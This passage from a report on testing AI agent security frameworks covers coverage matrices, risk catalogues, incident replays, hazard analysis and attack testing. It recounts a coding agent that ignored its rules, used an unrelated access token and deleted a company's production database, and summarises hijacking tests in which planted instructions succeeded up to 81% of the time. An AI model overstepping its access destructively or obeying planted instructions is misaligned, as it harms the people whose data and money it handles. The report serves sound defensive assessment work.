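The page also refers to eleven OWASP risks, but OWASP published a top ten. The extra item is "Agent Untraceability", meaning that nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. Microsoft doesn't explain where it came from. It may come from OWASP's separate scoring system for agentic risks, whose own list of ten has the same title at number nine, but this is a guess. The addition slightly improves the toolkit's result, because the toolkit gets a "full" for it. Without it, the score is seven out of ten.

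A second Microsoft page, *OWASP Compliance*, follows the published list and marks both supply chain risks and memory poisoning as "Covered", while the longer assessment calls both partial. The two pages also cite different parts of the toolkit. For supply chain risks, *OWASP Compliance* cites an inventory of models and data, whereas the longer assessment says the toolkit produces no software inventory. These may be two different kinds of inventory, or one page may be older than the other. A customer who wants to know whether the toolkit covers memory poisoning could ask for a demonstration with a planted note.

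Even an accurate mapping would describe only the product, and the shop needs to know about its own installation. The toolkit could include a good check on tool calls, but the shop's builder might have left the refund tool off the list of tools to check, or temporarily switched the check to warnings and forgotten to switch it back. To show that the control operates, the builder would have to provide the settings in use, evidence that every refund passes through the check, and several months of records of refunds the check held.

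Telukunta and colleagues applied a different standard to 22 tools and found that none fully covers the risks that emerge when agents interact. They also scored 35 public deployments and placed all of them in the lowest band of their maturity scale. These results rest on public information and the researchers' own framework, and the scores do little to show which deployments are doing better. Still, a circuit breaker and a limit on calls can earn "full" for cascading failures under Microsoft's rule but might score low under a stricter one.

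## Testing coverage against a catalogue of risks

Microsoft's table of OWASP risks is a small example of a common test, in which someone checks a control set against a list of risks and counts how many it addresses. The resulting percentage depends on the list, how generous the scoring is and whether all risks are weighted equally. At least two of the published studies also describe their own percentages incorrectly.

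### The matrix and its score

A risk-by-control matrix has a row for each risk and a column for each control. Each cell holds a score for how well that control deals with that risk. Here is one for the refund system, with illustrative scores from 1 (little or no help) to 3 (direct help):

| Risk | Running-total check | Approval only through the manager's account | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer splits a large refund into small ones | 3 | 1 | 3 |
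| A note in the shared memory falsely claims approval | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A customer gets $90 for a vase that arrived intact | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The manager approves requests without reading them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The refund agent turns down customers from poorer districts more often | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The running total gets a 2 for the vase because it limits the loss without judging the claim. Coverage is then the share of risks whose best score reaches a chosen threshold:

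coverage = number of risks at or above the threshold ÷ number of risks

With the same controls, the shop covers three of its five risks (60%) at a threshold of 2 but only two (40%) at a threshold of 3.

To compare frameworks, an assessor uses one column for each framework instead of one for each control. The matrix can then reveal a risk that every framework misses, unlike gap tables that compare frameworks with one another.

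The formula counts a $5 nuisance and a $50,000 fraud equally. A weighted version fixes this:

weighted coverage = total weight of the covered risks ÷ total weight of all risks

The natural way to weight risks is by expected harm, which is the likelihood of each risk multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a control set covers eight of ten risks, so its unweighted coverage is 80%. If the other two account for 60% of the expected harm, its weighted coverage is only 40%. This can easily happen because the risks that are easiest to write controls for aren't necessarily the ones with the most expected harm.

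The weights are hard to get. The shop could use last year's refund losses, if it kept records. Weights for rare or new dangers have to come mostly from expert opinion. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. Answers like these might help a government set priorities, but they don't help a shop decide how much weight to give refund errors.

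Leaving out the weights amounts to giving every risk the same weight. It would be better to publish the unweighted figure with a range for the weighted one. If the two uncovered risks might account for 30% to 60% of the harm, the weighted coverage is between 40% and 70%.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) contains a much larger matrix, with 193 threats and 16 frameworks. The paper, written in March 2026, responds to NIST's request for information on agent security. The 16 frameworks do not include ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Controls Matrix or AIUC-1.

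The team started with an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. They had a generative AI model look for threats in the components described there and explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes only this reviewer.

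Most of the reduction from 1,700 to 193 seems to come from grouping. According to the method section, about 1,700 threats still remained after the review. The 193 scored items are headings with several threats under each. For example, one heading on approval covers tired reviewers who approve everything, hijacked keyboard shortcuts, and requests that go through automatically when nobody answers in time. The last threat matters to the shop because a fraudster could send a large refund request on a Friday evening and wait for the deadline to pass. A framework that dealt only with tired reviewers could still get credit for the whole heading.

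Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework on each heading from 1 to 3, where 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate, indirect coverage, and 3 means direct and specific mitigation. They count a threat as covered if it scores 2 or 3. The table gives some of their results. The numbers of threats and some of the shares in the last column are calculated from their published figures.

| Framework | What it is | Scored 2 or 3 | Scored 3 |
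|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Five linked documents, including the top ten | 65.3% (126) | 14.5% (28) |
| CDAO toolkit | The US Defense Department's guide to responsible generative AI | 62.2% (120) | 4.7% (9) |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | A threat list with defences, by two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% (120) | 3.1% (6) |
| MITRE ATLAS | A public catalogue of attacks on AI systems | 52.8% (102) | 9.8% (19) |
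| ENISA framework | The EU cybersecurity agency's practices for AI | 50.8% (98) | 1.0% (2) |
| NIST AI RMF | The framework together with NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy | 48.7% (94) | 5.2% (10) |
| GAO framework | A US government guide for auditing AI | 40.9% (79) | 0% (0) |

OWASP has the highest coverage on either threshold, but the 65.3% figure greatly overstates how much direct guidance it gives. Of the 126 threats it covers, 98 get only moderate, indirect guidance. A builder would find direct guidance for about one in seven of the threats in the catalogue.

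The threshold also changes how the frameworks rank. MITRE ATLAS ranks fourth if a score of 2 counts as coverage and second if a 3 is required, because it names specific attack techniques. The GAO's guide covers two-fifths of the threats at the lower threshold and none at the higher one, as one would expect from a document that lists questions for auditors and leaves the technical answers to others.

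Nguyen and colleagues scored NIST's AI RMF and the taxonomy together to get the 48.7%. The AI RMF contains no list of attacks, and much of the credit for specific threats comes from the taxonomy, so a company that follows only the AI RMF shouldn't claim this figure.

### Strong and weak categories

The 193 threats fall into nine categories. Averaged over all sixteen frameworks, these are the strongest and weakest:

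| Category | Number of threats | Average score (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 16 | 1.578 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | 1.543 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | 1.369 |
| Data leakage | 34 | 1.340 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | 1.231 |

Non-determinism means that the same input can lead to different behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues say it scores low because most frameworks assume predictable software. The averages overstate coverage, because a framework with almost nothing to offer on a threat still gets a 1. An average of 1.231 is only about 12% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top.

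The number of threats in a category implicitly sets its weight in the coverage score. Injection, which includes planted instructions, has seven threats, while non-determinism has 34, so a framework could ignore injection completely and lose less than four percentage points. Non-determinism counts for more because the model and the team divided it into more separate threats, not because anyone decided it was five times as important.

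Five headings got a 1 from every framework:

- misuse of efficiency settings and resource limits
- data leakage through the planning state of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible sequences of actions
- unpredictable planning with the same method
- unpredictable planning with hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into smaller tasks
- "other" ways to exploit trust between agents

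The five entries that no framework covers are less alarming than that gap suggests. Three concern two planning methods that the refund system doesn't need. The last is a leftover heading, which a framework could hardly address deliberately. The manager's load of forty requests an hour is a bigger problem for the shop than all three planning threats, even though several frameworks address human oversight.

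The list has weaknesses. Threats about tools that run without the user seeing them appear under two headings, with much the same content. Some entries are hardly security threats. In one, customers who want a refund get passed between three agents, and nobody notices the pattern because each agent's feedback goes into a separate database. This is worth fixing, but it isn't an attack. Nguyen and colleagues describe the items as plausible routes of attack, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities in any product.

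The scores are also uncertain because the method section doesn't mention a second team scoring the frameworks independently. A gap of a few points therefore means little, but there is surely a real difference between OWASP, at 65.3%, and the weakest framework, the US Defense Innovation Unit's responsible AI guidelines, at 6.2%.

### Does no framework cover most of any category?

According to the abstract, no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". Read in the ordinary way, this contradicts the study's own results. OWASP's overall coverage of 65.3% is an average of its coverage in the nine categories, weighted by their size, so it must cover 65.3% or more of at least one category.

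The category averages lead to the same conclusion. OWASP averages 2.16 across the 19 identity and provenance threats, or 41 points in total. If every threat scored 1, the total would be 19. Each covered threat can add at most two points, so the other 22 points require at least 11 covered threats, a majority of the 19.

The mistake probably comes from a caption in the analysis section, where Nguyen and colleagues write that no category reaches an average of 1.6 across the sixteen frameworks. They treat 1.6 as the point where "a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage". That is a claim about all the frameworks taken together, but they seem to have restated it in the abstract as a claim about each one.

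Even the caption's version doesn't quite follow from the averages. If every covered threat scored exactly 2, an average of 1.5 would mean that half of the scores counted as coverage. Memory poisoning averages 1.578, so anywhere from 29% to 58% of its scores could be 2 or above, depending on how many are 3s. The abstract's sentence is false, and it is only safe to conclude that average coverage is low in every category.

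### Eight gaps in AIUC-1

A percentage doesn't tell anyone what to fix. OWASP's crosswalk with AIUC-1, released on 25 May 2026, is more helpful in this respect. It maps the standard's requirements to the ten agent risks in both directions, and its gap analysis identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. Five themes stand out, which in the refund system would mean roughly this:

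| Theme | In the refund system |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | The payment tool can tell which agent is calling it |
| Runtime containment | An agent that misbehaves can reach very little while it runs |
| Architectural monitoring | Someone watches the traffic between all three agents as well as each agent alone |
| Supply chain attestation | The builder has proof of where the payment tool came from and that nobody altered it |
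| Schema controls | Messages have a fixed format, so "approved" is a field that only the manager's account can fill |

Most of these concern the connections between parts of a system. An assessor could test the refund agent thoroughly by itself and find nothing wrong, even though the records agent could still pass it a false approval.

The choice of risk list partly determines which gaps appear. Prompt injection is a gap in the Cloud Security Alliance's comparison but isn't among the main themes here. A builder with an AIUC-1 certificate would benefit from reading both comparisons.

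The result also dates quickly, because AIUC-1 is revised every quarter and later versions may have closed some of the eight gaps. The April revision had already put more weight on verified identities, but identity was still among the gaps in May. The crosswalk shows only that an assessor working from the standard might not ask about these areas, not that builders with the certificate suffer more attacks.

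### Counting flaws instead of risks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) states in its abstract that the NIST AI RMF "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". This figure measures something quite different from coverage, so it may not be the harsher verdict it seems.

Five researchers read three documents line by line: the AI RMF, the UK data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They looked for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written, and found 136. They rated each flaw for likelihood, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then checked a selection, and the team kept a finding only if at least three experts accepted it.

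The "compliance-security gap" is the share of these flaws that count as high or extremely high risk:

gap = flaws rated high or extremely high ÷ all flaws found

This formula doesn't use an outside list of risks. A document with a single flaw, rated high, would have a gap of 100%, while one with a hundred flaws, half of them rated high, would have a gap of 50%. Adding harmless flaws to a document would lower its gap. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many risks the AI RMF addresses, and it isn't comparable to Nguyen and colleagues' 48.7%.

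The published numbers also disagree with one another. One table gives 78 flaws for ALTAI and 28 for the AI RMF, while another table and the detailed discussion have them the other way round. The counts by severity don't reproduce the percentages either:

| Document | Published gap | Gap from the published counts |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 69.23% | 49 of 78, or 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 75.00% | 17 of 28, or 60.7% |
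| UK toolkit | 80.00% | 19 of 30, or 63.3% |

The middle column may use a different cut-off for "high". The ranking is too unreliable to use, because the three documents are nearly tied on the counts and the discussion gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

Of the 78 flaws the researchers attribute to NIST, 32 were processes without enough detail and 20 were ambiguous wording. They objected to phrases such as "acceptable limits" and "exceeds risk tolerances", which organisations can interpret as they like. The shop's blank threshold shows what can follow. Agreement between the researchers was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They note that these documents weren't written mainly as security standards, and direct their criticism at organisations that use them as if they were.

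### Reading along the rows

In a matrix with risks as rows and frameworks as columns, each column shows how much one framework covers, and each row shows how many frameworks address one risk. A group at MIT has mapped a very large number of documents this way.

Their list of risks is the AI Risk Repository. For its 2024 release, researchers reviewed more than 17,000 records and collected over 700 risks, which they sorted into 23 subdomains, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. In MIT CSAIL's announcement, Neil Thompson, one of the lead researchers, called it a "comprehensive checklist" that could show whether everyone was focusing on one type of risk and overlooking others.

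MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* compares the repository's risks with more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, as they stood on 23 March 2026. The documents come from an archive at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A language model rates how well each document covers each subdomain. MIT AI Risk Initiative reports these extremes:

| Most documents | Fewest documents |
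|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Multi-agent risks are among the least covered, which fits the complaint that older frameworks contain little guidance for the shop on messages between agents. But the number of documents covering a risk doesn't show whether useful controls exist for it. A builder can use one good document that explains how agents should verify each other, even if the other thousand omit the subject. A risk could also have a high count because many documents make the same vague remark about security.

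The ratings are rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before going on to more than 950. CSET dates the expanded version to April 2026, and a systematic validation study is still under way. The model tends to find coverage wherever a text uses governance language, so the low counts are more believable than the high ones. Most of the archive consists of US government documents, many of them only proposals, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the world.

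Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments against 29 risks and found an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 3. Coverage of economic and societal risks scored especially low. The average is low partly because a 3 requires enforcement mechanisms, which a voluntary framework can hardly have. The scale also starts at 0, so 0.64 isn't comparable with the averages from Nguyen and colleagues, whose scale starts at 1.

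Inconsistent terms for controls can also cause errors in a coverage matrix. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes a fragmented set of frameworks that use terms inconsistently, and proposes a preliminary taxonomy of mitigations. Without a taxonomy, an assessor might count "human approval" and "transaction authorisation" as two protections when both refer to the same button in the shop's system.

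### NIST's attack taxonomy as a test list

A shared list of attacks would make coverage scores easier to compare, and the draft taxonomy that NIST released in November 2026 is a reasonable candidate. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its two indexes allow precise references to individual attacks, so two assessors could use the same entry as a row and know that they were scoring the same thing. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards by giving them a common language.

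Assessors should wait for the final version before publishing scores, because comments on the draft could still change the entries. They should also avoid using it alone to judge NIST's own overlays, which start from the same taxonomy. A high score would mostly show that NIST had followed its own procedure. The 48.7% above has a similar problem, because Nguyen and colleagues included the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, by Hamin and five colleagues, in what they scored.

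The taxonomy lists only attacks, so a control set could address every entry and still do nothing about a refund agent that issues refunds nobody requested, or a manager who approves everything without reviewing it.

One remedy is to add lists that have a different starting point. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an analogy between groups of agents and human societies, and sorts risks into four layers: the system an agent runs on, its communication with others, its beliefs and goals, and its compliance with laws and norms. One of the risks is a misinformation loop, in which agents repeat each other's mistakes until an error looks like a consensus. In the shop, the records agent might misread an order as undelivered, the orchestrator might repeat this in its summary, and the refund agent might treat the two messages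 as independent confirmation. The layers are broad and the paper doesn't measure how often these risks occur, but a builder who had worked only through a list of attacks might not have thought of the misinformation loop.

### How many risks are missing from the list?

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many risks are missing from every list. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. Software engineers have adapted the method for inspections, in which several people independently read the same design or code and list its defects.

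Suppose two people independently list the risks of an agent system. One finds 60, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second person found 30 of the first person's 60 risks, which is half. If that person found half of all the risks, then the 50 on the second list are half of the total, and the total is 100. As a formula:

estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) ÷ number of shared risks = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

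Together the two people have seen 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different risks, so an estimated 20 are on neither list. The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

| Shared risks | Estimated total | Different risks seen | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 30 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 75 | 70 | 5 |

The method assumes that the lists are independent, but lists of AI risks often aren't. Suppose there are 100 risks, and the second person reads the first list before finishing their own. They replace ten risks that only they had found with ten copied from the first list. Both lists are as long as before, but they now share 40 risks, so the estimated total falls to 75, which implies that only five are missing from both lists. In fact 30 are missing, ten more than before the copying.

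Much of this copying is hard to avoid. Nguyen and colleagues use OWASP's list and its incidents in their survey, and Abuadbba and colleagues discuss an earlier OWASP list as an influence on the field. Language models are also trained on published lists, so asking two models for threats, or the same model twice, probably gives far more overlap than asking two independent experts. The estimate is also too low when some risks are hard to notice, because both people tend to miss them.

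Other errors push the estimate up. If one list covers attacks and the other covers accidents, they will share few risks even if each is nearly complete for its own subject. The overlap will also look too small if an assessor fails to recognise one risk under two names. The method also needs a fixed definition of a single risk, and Nguyen and colleagues' material could be counted as 193 risks or about 1,700.

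Given these limits, capture–recapture suits several people reading one system or document better than it suits comparing published catalogues. Madhavan and colleagues had nearly ideal conditions for it, with five people who first read each document separately, but they didn't estimate how many flaws all five had missed, which they list as a limitation of their study.

The shop could try it in an afternoon. Two engineers who know the refund system would each list what could go wrong, without talking to each other or looking at OWASP's list first. If one finds 12 risks, the other finds 9, and 6 risks are on both lists, they have found 15 of an estimated 18. If 7 are on both lists, they have found 14 of about 15. The shop can't tell from numbers this small whether one risk is missing or three, but either result is a good reason to ask the person who handles refund complaints before calling the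 list finished.

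## Testing coverage against incidents, hazards and attacks

Checking a control set against a risk catalogue tests it only against dangers that someone has already written down. The shop can look for other dangers by studying a real failure, working out how each part of its system could act wrongly, or asking people to attack the system.

### Replaying an incident

In an incident replay, an assessor takes a real failure and identifies the controls that should have prevented it, detected it or limited the damage. The assessor then determines whether each control was missing from the framework, was in the framework but never adopted by the company, or was adopted but failed. Only a control missing from the framework is a reason to change the framework.

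PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its main database on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent (the tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The backups stored in the volume seemed to be deleted too.

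Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, so this was probably a control incident under the October practices. A replay gives roughly this:

| Control | Purpose | State in April 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions against destructive commands | Prevent | In the agent's rules, which it ignored | Adopted, ineffective |
| A token that covers only the task | Prevent | PocketOS had made the token for managing web domains, but it could also delete production data | Not adopted |
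| A confirmation that the agent can't give itself | Prevent | None in Railway's API | Not adopted |
| An alert about unusual activity | Detect | Neither company's account mentions one | Nine seconds left no time to act on it |
| A delay before a deletion becomes final | Limit | 48 hours in Railway's dashboard, none in its API | Adopted in one place only |
| Backups stored away from the data | Limit | The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old; Railway also kept copies offsite | Adopted, but the backup PocketOS could use was out of date |

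Published frameworks already included these controls. SP 800-53 has long covered least privilege and backups, and Singapore's framework had recommended human approval for irreversible actions three months earlier. Adding more controls to the frameworks would therefore not have helped PocketOS much.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, such as one project, but not in what they can do there. A token for the right project might still have been able to delete that project's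 database.

Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. Replaying that loss as a test soon afterwards would have exposed the gap before it affected PocketOS. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups.

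Replays rely on hindsight and on whoever wrote the account. Crane quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke, but this is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it is accurate. Public records also contain errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered everything. A news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday.

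The shop can run the same replay on itself, checking whether any file an agent can read contains the payment password and whether anyone could get the money back.

### The study of 480 incidents

One replay can't show which failures are common. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It looked for signs that organisations were doing what the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and the GDPR call for once a system is in use.

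The initial dataset had 1,365 records. Keeping only relevant incidents from 2020 onwards left 1,123, and removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two more rounds of review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other incidents that didn't fit. These filters might therefore have excluded a case in which a fraudster deceived a refund agent.

Software then coded the incidents, mostly by searching the reports for keywords. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown", for example, counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system. Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet compared this coding with expert judgement. The main results were:

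| What the coding looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Reports of serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents where the researchers thought it applied |
| Overall alignment with the NIST AI RMF | High in 48.8% |
| Recall, suspension or removal (part of the NIST score) | Present in 57.5% |
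| Continuous monitoring (part of the NIST score) | Present in 9.4% |
| GDPR safeguards | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |

The 48.8% is less encouraging than it sounds because it comes largely from companies that withdrew a system, typically after the harm and under outside pressure. A shop whose agents overpaid for six months could score well by switching them off after a newspaper found out. The study's labels are also loose. For example, the study puts continuous monitoring under NIST's Manage 1, but NIST puts monitoring after deployment under Manage 4.

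The companies counted in the 77.1% could hardly have breached Article 72, which covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply yet. Journalists also rarely describe a company's monitoring, even when it exists. The study has a separate category for insufficient evidence but applied it very differently across the frameworks. It mostly treated a report that didn't mention monitoring as evidence of non-compliance with the AI Act, but put most reports that didn't mention data protection in the insufficient evidence category. That choice may largely explain the gap between 77.1% non-compliance for the AI Act and 4.1% for the GDPR.

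The figure from Mumtaz and colleagues measures how much compliance is visible to the public, which matters to outsiders who want to hold a company to account. It does not measure coverage. The AI Act and the AI RMF both call for monitoring, so they would get credit for it in a risk-by-control matrix even if no company did any.

The sample also has no comparison group, because every case in it is a failure. If about 77% of AI systems that never cause trouble also leave no public trace of monitoring, the 77.1% figure would not be evidence that monitoring prevents incidents.

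In the study, companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. The researchers warn that the group is small, that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that incidents a company resolves quietly rarely reach the database. Their coding for Article 72 also used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so the difference is partly a result of the coding.

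A more direct test of coverage would have two people independently replay each of fifty randomly chosen incidents from this set. The share of incidents in which a given framework lacked the decisive control would measure the gap in its coverage, though many public reports are probably not detailed enough for this test.

### Incident records in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers large language models as components of software and is separate from its list for agents. The ranking had always been based on practitioners' judgement, but for the August 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also used thousands of real incidents. The security company ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, reports that the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them had enough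 detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so that one noisy year of data couldn't overturn the vote.

The vote and the incident records differed most on two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software then act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident records. It finished seventh, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Both the vote and the records supported a higher rank for excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, and it rose from sixth place to third.

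OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to teams fighting it hard, so that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims didn't recognise them. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in products. If a fraudster talked the refund agent into paying $90, the shop would probably book it as an ordinary loss and wouldn't report it to a database. Ranking prompt injection first therefore relies on expert judgement, which seems right given how easily testers still succeed with it. The shop should give its own refund records much more than a quarter of the weight, since they describe its own losses.

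OWASP also publishes quarterly roundups of incidents. The roundup for July to September 2026 matches each selected case to entries in OWASP's two lists. This shows whether a list names the risk, but a full replay would also check whether the advice under that entry would have stopped the incident. SC Media reports that the first-quarter roundup traced many problems to misconfigurations, excessive permissions and design flaws, much like those at PocketOS.

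### Hazard analysis

Incidents show only what has already gone wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk industries, starts from a system's design instead. Its premise is that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. For example, when one customer obtained three $60 refunds, the agent, the payment tool and the check on single payments all worked as designed.

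The analyst first names the losses that matter, such as the shop paying money it doesn't owe or a customer not getting money they are owed, and the states of the system that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who can give commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. For each command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe, under four headings. Here is a version for the refund system:

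| Command | Given wrongly | Not given when needed | Given too early or too late | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent pays | For a vase that arrived intact | A valid claim goes unpaid | Before the records agent has found the order | Doesn't apply, since a payment is a single act |
| The manager approves | Without reading the complaint | A fair request gets no answer | After the customer has already had the money another way | One approval stays valid for later refunds |
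| The software holds a payment | For a $5 refund | A second $90 refund goes through | After the money has left | It releases the payment because nobody answered by Friday evening |
| The shop cuts off the refund agent | Over one mistaken complaint | Nobody on the night shift has the authority | After forty wrong payments | The agent restarts before anyone knows the cause |

The analyst then works out how each case could arise and writes a constraint to prevent it. Before that, the shop can compare the list with published documents to see what they leave out:

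| Unsafe command | October practices from the three US agencies | OWASP's ten agent risks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays people who never asked | Covered, by limits on access and ways to block it | Covered, under rogue agents |
| The agent restarts too soon | Covered, by practice 7 | No entry of its own |
| The manager approves without reading | Outside the definition of an incident, because the agent did nothing uninstructed | Covered if a persuasive agent caused it |
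| The software releases an unanswered request | Outside the definition, for the same reason | No entry of its own |
| A valid claim goes unpaid | Mostly outside it | No entry of its own |

The unpaid claim is the easiest to miss, because security documents concentrate on actions an agent shouldn't take. OWASP's advice on excessive agency, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, also focuses on preventing such actions, by giving the agent fewer tools, functions and permissions. This makes wrongful payments less likely but could make wrongful refusals more likely. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 is a better place to look for wrongful refusals. Nguyen and colleagues' catalogue of 193 threats does include the unanswered request, as one item under a heading on approval.

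*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe command it identifies is an order to stop the agent that comes after the agent has already produced something harmful. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the alert may sit in a queue or the decision procedure may take longer than the agent needs to cause harm. At PocketOS the agent needed nine seconds, so only blocking the action beforehand or undoing it afterwards could have helped.

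They also used a related method to look for gaps in what developers and regulators have published about such controls. They found four kinds of action with no named person or team responsible, including pausing or restricting a system. One named role could expand a model's deployment, but no named role could shrink it. The companies may well have filled these gaps internally, but an outsider can't check. The shop can easily make the same mistake if it lets three people raise the $100 limit without making anyone responsible for lowering it.

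A third method in the same paper is to look for ways that controls that work as designed can become less effective through ordinary use. In one pattern, reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, so they check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even careful reviewers with plenty of time have this problem. The shop's manager would face it whenever the approval screen opened with the refund agent's summary, so the screen should show the complaint and the order first. In another pattern, a company switches to a new model but keeps alerts that it tuned to the old one, and the alerts suddenly no longer fit.

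These methods depend heavily on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect other people to draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same sources. They also don't rank their hazards, because they lacked the operational data to do so. A language model suggested many of their scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to this kind of AI-assisted analysis and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the results, or a report that goes out with unresolved errors. A shop that has a model fill in the table above should still have someone from the refunds desk read every cell.

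Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, go further and turn hazards into rules that software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. They derive two rules from the losses of privacy and timely notice. No email may contain details that are private to someone other than the recipient, and each change to an event must lead directly to one email per attendee.

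Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four groups, covering flows that the software blocks, requires, permits without asking, or allows only after a person confirms them. Required flows are the useful addition for the shop because they catch omissions. For example, a rule could require every refusal to lead to a message about how to appeal. The work is still at an early stage. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their design and planned to build the software that would enforce it.

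### Attacking the system

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, but not how easily someone could make it happen. Testers have to attempt the attacks to find out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early measurement in January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Testers planted instructions in material that an agent would read and counted how often the agent carried them out. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models on the AgentDojo benchmark.

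The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded against the model 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the same model, using some of the tasks and holding back others for the final test. Their strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so anyone who saw only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the testers hadn't designed them for.

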